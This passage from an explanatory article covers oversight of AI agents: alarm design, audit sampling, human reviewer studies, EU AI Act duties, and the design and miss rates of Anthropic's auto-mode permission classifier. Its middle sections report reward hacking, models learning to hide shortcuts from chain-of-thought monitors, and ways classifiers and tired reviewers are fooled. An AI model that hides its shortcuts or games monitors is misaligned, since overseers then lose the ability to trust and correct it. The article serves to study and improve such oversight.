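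The count matters because a recent timestamp shows only that the monitor ran. A program running 67 empty checks would still have updated the timestamp every day. The second machine matters because a program can't report a failure that also stops it. When the assistant's computer was shut down near the end of the reader's 12-day trial, both the reader and the program monitoring it stopped.

The agent should not be able to write to the heartbeat file. The user's messages all went unanswered for 13 hours after the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the software around the agent reserved for a control file. If that file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a short acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and it deleted that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The software now blocks the agent from writing to reserved files.

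### Alarms that depend on the broken part

In another incident, the gateway that connects the assistant to its messaging apps was down for nine hours, and three safeguards failed to alert anyone. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alarm channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but sent no message, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked.

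The operators' new rule was that an alarm must not depend on the part it reports on. To apply it, an engineer can list everything an alarm needs to reach its recipient, such as a server, a network connection and a login service. If the list includes the monitored part, the alarm needs another route. For example, an alarm about the company's email server could go out by text message through an outside provider. The engineer should then switch off the monitored part, preferably during quiet hours, and confirm that the alarm still arrives.

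### "Found nothing" and "could not look"

During the 60-day silence, a backup to an external drive kept failing with a permission error. The operators tested six explanations over several weeks and disproved each one. The cause was a macOS security setting that denied scheduled jobs access to the drive. The setting also blocked the tools they were using to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

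The operators changed the tools to capture error messages separately and to record a blocked search as "sandbox_denied". A check in the invoice system could follow the same principle by always reporting how much it examined. Suppose it looks for duplicate payments:

| Result | Invoices examined | Duplicates | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found nothing | 10,000 | 0 | Pay |
| Found a problem | 10,000 | 3 | Hold three invoices |
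| Looked at only part | 6,200 | 0 | Pay those 6,200, and treat the check as broken for the rest |
| Could not look | 0 | Unknown | Treat the check as broken |

If the software recorded only the number of duplicates, it might enter 0 in the last row, and the harness would pay every invoice. The separate status lets the harness apply the company's rule for a broken check, such as paying small invoices and holding large ones.

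Partial results can also cause false alarms. The automated reader once examined only the first 2,000 characters of an intact report. Because its sample ended in the middle of a word, it flagged the report to the operators as cut off.

### Optimising against a check

Even when its code works as intended, a check can also become less useful if people or software select outputs because they pass it. Agents did this when they repeated queries until one passed.

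Suppose the invoice company's engineers keep adjusting the prompt so that fewer records fail the addition check. They may settle on a prompt that makes the model calculate every total itself, as in the earlier €1,190 example. No records then fail the check, but it no longer detects missing items.

Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can favour breaking a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

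Suppose a shortcut adds 10 points to the score, and a monitor catches one shortcut in five and subtracts 30 points each time. The average penalty is 6 points, so the shortcut still gains 4 on average. Doubling the penalty to 60 raises the average penalty to 12, which is more than the shortcut adds. But if the model learns to hide its shortcuts so that the monitor catches only one in ten, the average penalty falls back to 6 and the shortcut gains 4 points again.

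Monitors can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

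Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), specifies that the 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning, and that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts rose by that much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. An operator who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

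Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a small amount of training against a reasoning monitor made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents learned to hide their intentions and still took shortcuts at a significant rate. Earlier evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor is inconsistent, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*.

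*CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this reduces performance somewhat, because it is difficult to tell when a model has begun to hide its intentions. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The invoice company can similarly keep one check out of all training and prompt adjustments. For example, it could compare payments with suppliers' statements each month and never use the results to choose a prompt. If a new prompt halves the number of addition-check failures but the monthly comparison finds as many wrong payments as before, the prompt has probably made the errors harder to detect.

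## Automated checks compared with human review

Many companies rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. How well this works depends on the person's role, because a chat user, an operator who approves actions and an auditor who samples finished work see different information and can take different actions.

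| Reviewer | Sees | When | How often | Power to stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | One reply | Before relying on it | Every reply | Can ignore the reply |
| Operator | One proposed action | Before it runs | Every action that needs permission | Can block it |
| Auditor | The finished record and its source | Days or weeks later | A sample | Can only prevent repeats |
| Automated gate | The tool call and any data that engineers have connected | Before it runs | Every action | Can block it |

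In the invoice system, an operator would see a request to pay a supplier €2,910, with a button to approve it. An auditor comparing the invoice with the record could notice that €2,910 is the account balance, but by then the bank would already have paid.

One person can have two of these roles, as when a programmer approves a coding agent's commands and later reviews its code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether people who are careful in one role are also careful in the other.

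### A test of 1,053 human reviewers

The largest direct comparison of human operators with an automated gate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In "auto mode", a classifier built from a language model makes these decisions instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It never ran that command, whatever the tester decided. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published enough numbers to work out how the decisions overlapped:

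| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so they added almost nothing to it.

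The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in this result, since it reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not have destroyed their own work, so they might have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless commands each side would have blocked.

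Its data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded them and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode, possibly based on the task, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm.

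### How the permission classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system in detail. An action goes through these steps:

1. The harness immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user has permitted with a narrow rule. It ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
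2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them in the project's version history.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools.
4. The classifier answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
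5. If the answer is to block, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.
6. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the run.

The harness hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It hides tool results because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. The disadvantage is that the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

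Anthropic tested this version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real behaviour, but it is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the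 project's shared history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. In tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, this lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another outside evaluation, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 hijacking attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so that evaluation provides little evidence about the classifier.

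Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is reviewers' tendency to stop reading requests after approving many similar ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An automated gate isn't subject to this fatigue, but an attacker can look for commands it misses.

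Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result too much and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that it causes. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a clerk approves the €2,910 because the model extracted it. They commit an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as when a clerk skips an invoice because no check raised an alarm.

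The strength of the bias depends on the people and the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue with an AI's help. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7% of cases) and corrected a mistake thanks to good advice 29 times. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

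Some of the automation bias in experiments may come from participants who have no reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all had experts do tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. This is a good reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure would apply to engineers working on their own systems.

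People watching for a rare signal detect a smaller share of them as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). If a model improved from 100 wrong invoices a day to ten, a clerk reviewing its work would therefore probably be more likely to overlook each remaining error.

### People checking an agent's finished work

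Reviewers who have time to inspect a finished result do better, but they still miss many silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the provided automated tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

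Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed it, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

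A failed test seemed to make participants more careful about the next output, but not much beyond it. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, so the effect may not be real.

A better display may not make reviewers much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an agent that uses a web browser and shows each of its steps. When people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and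 when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation may help more. People rely on an AI less when they have to do this, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. For example, a clerk who audits invoices could type in the total from the document, and the software would show the model's figure only if the two differed.

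### Faults that no check covers

An important advantage of human review is that people can notice errors nobody has described in advance. In the personal-assistant system described earlier, a person reading the output was the first to notice about 70% of the silent failures. The reader didn't need a specific rule to recognize that a digest had invented a crisis at a software company. User complaints also led Anthropic to investigate its degraded models in 2025.

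People also decide what counts as correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants change their requirements while the agent was working, and one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. An automated check can only apply the requirement it was set up with. After a change like the cleaning budget move described earlier, the check will pass every wrong entry until someone updates it.

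*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of US food-assistance payments to estimate how much ordinary review adds to AI checks. An AI flags suspicious cases for people to correct. In the combined version, people also review cases that the AI didn't flag. The table shows how many jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors.

| AI's detection of the errors it could in principle find | Review of flagged cases only | Combined review |
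|---|---|---|
| Lower than in the main simulation | 17 | 25 |
| Perfect | 21 | 27 |

Even perfect detection doesn't help with types of error the AI can't see, so the combined version does better in both rows. These results come from a model with assumed rates, such as 80% of flags being real, not from a trial.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor doesn't have to read everything to discover a common fault. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one error, this must be no more than 5%, which gives

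n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At an error rate of 1%, n is 299. At €5 per invoice, that audit costs about €1,500. The same sample is much less useful for rarer errors:

| Error rate | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 299 outputs include an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |

A random sample finds common faults but usually misses rare ones, even expensive ones, because every output is equally likely to be selected. Suppose one of the day's 10,000 invoices would send €50,000 to a criminal. A sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including it.

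Auditors can improve those odds by selecting invoices in proportion to their value. If the day's payments add up to €15 million, each draw has a 1 in 300 chance of selecting the €50,000 invoice, and 299 draws have about a 63% chance. But this method relies on the recorded amount, so if the model has turned €1,440 into €1.44, the auditor will almost never draw that invoice. A company can therefore check every large payment, take a random sample of the rest, and use a range limit to catch amounts that are too small.

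The calculation also assumes auditors recognise every error. If they recognised only 39% of errors, like the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, they would need to check about 760 invoices instead of 299 for the same chance of finding an error.

Auditors should sample the outputs that passed the automated checks, because those contain the errors the checks missed. In the earlier example of a check that caught 90 of 100 errors, only ten of the 9,712 unflagged invoices were wrong, so an auditor would have to read about 2,900 unflagged invoices for a 95% chance of finding an error.

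### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign people to oversee them. One group of these systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes tools that filter job applications, so an EU employer that used software like the ICE résumé scanner would have to comply. Another group consists of AI built into regulated products. An invoice system probably belongs to neither group.

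The duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

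Four articles matter most here. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

- Article 12 requires that a system can automatically record events, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely.
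- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

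Software can do nearly all of the logging and much of the monitoring. It can also be part of the oversight, because Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system. But automated checks alone can't satisfy the oversight duty, since Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people.

The people overseeing an AI system don't have to approve every action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that a person can override the system, not that one is always present. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arranged in advance can be compatible with the article. For example, a company might set an agent's limits beforehand and have trained staff respond to alarms. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match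 before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps a system's outputs provides no meaningful oversight, despite being formally involved. By that standard, permission prompts like those in Anthropic's test would be weak evidence of compliance.

People may not be able to oversee a fast agent effectively. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 of the EU AI Act for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse its actions. A clerk who had to approve 10,000 invoices in a ten-hour day would have 3.6 seconds for each. The Act also requires the degree of oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that no existing runtime system fully adjusts oversight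 in this way for each case.

Logs can help show that oversight took place, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that keeping them doesn't fulfil the duty to oversee. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* notes that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors also omit what the human reviewers did. A deployer could record which evidence a reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. If those records showed reviewers approving outputs after two seconds each, the deployer would know that its human check had probably stopped working.

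### Who should check for which fault

The best way to divide work between automated checks and human reviewers depends on whether engineers can describe the fault in advance, how quickly it has to be stopped and how often it occurs.

| Fault | Assign to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field or wrong format | Automated check | Code can test every output |
| Total that doesn't match the line items | Automated check | One sum settles it |
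| Payment above the amount owed | Automated check | An auditor would see it only after the bank had paid |
| Dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones | Automated check, plus a person for high-stakes changes | Operators tire, but classifiers misjudge consent |
| Plausible value with the wrong meaning, such as a delivery date entered as the invoice date | Both | A second model can screen every record, and an audit measures what it misses |
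| Gradual rise in the error rate | Both | Software tracks the counts, but people have to label the sample |
| Rare and very expensive error | Both | Code can hold every large payment for a person, while a random sample would usually miss the error |
| Check that passes everything | Both | Planted faults test the alarm, and an audit can reveal errors that should have set it off |
| Rule that no longer matches company policy | Human audit | The check applies the old rule correctly |
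| Fault that nobody foresaw | Human audit | No check for it exists |
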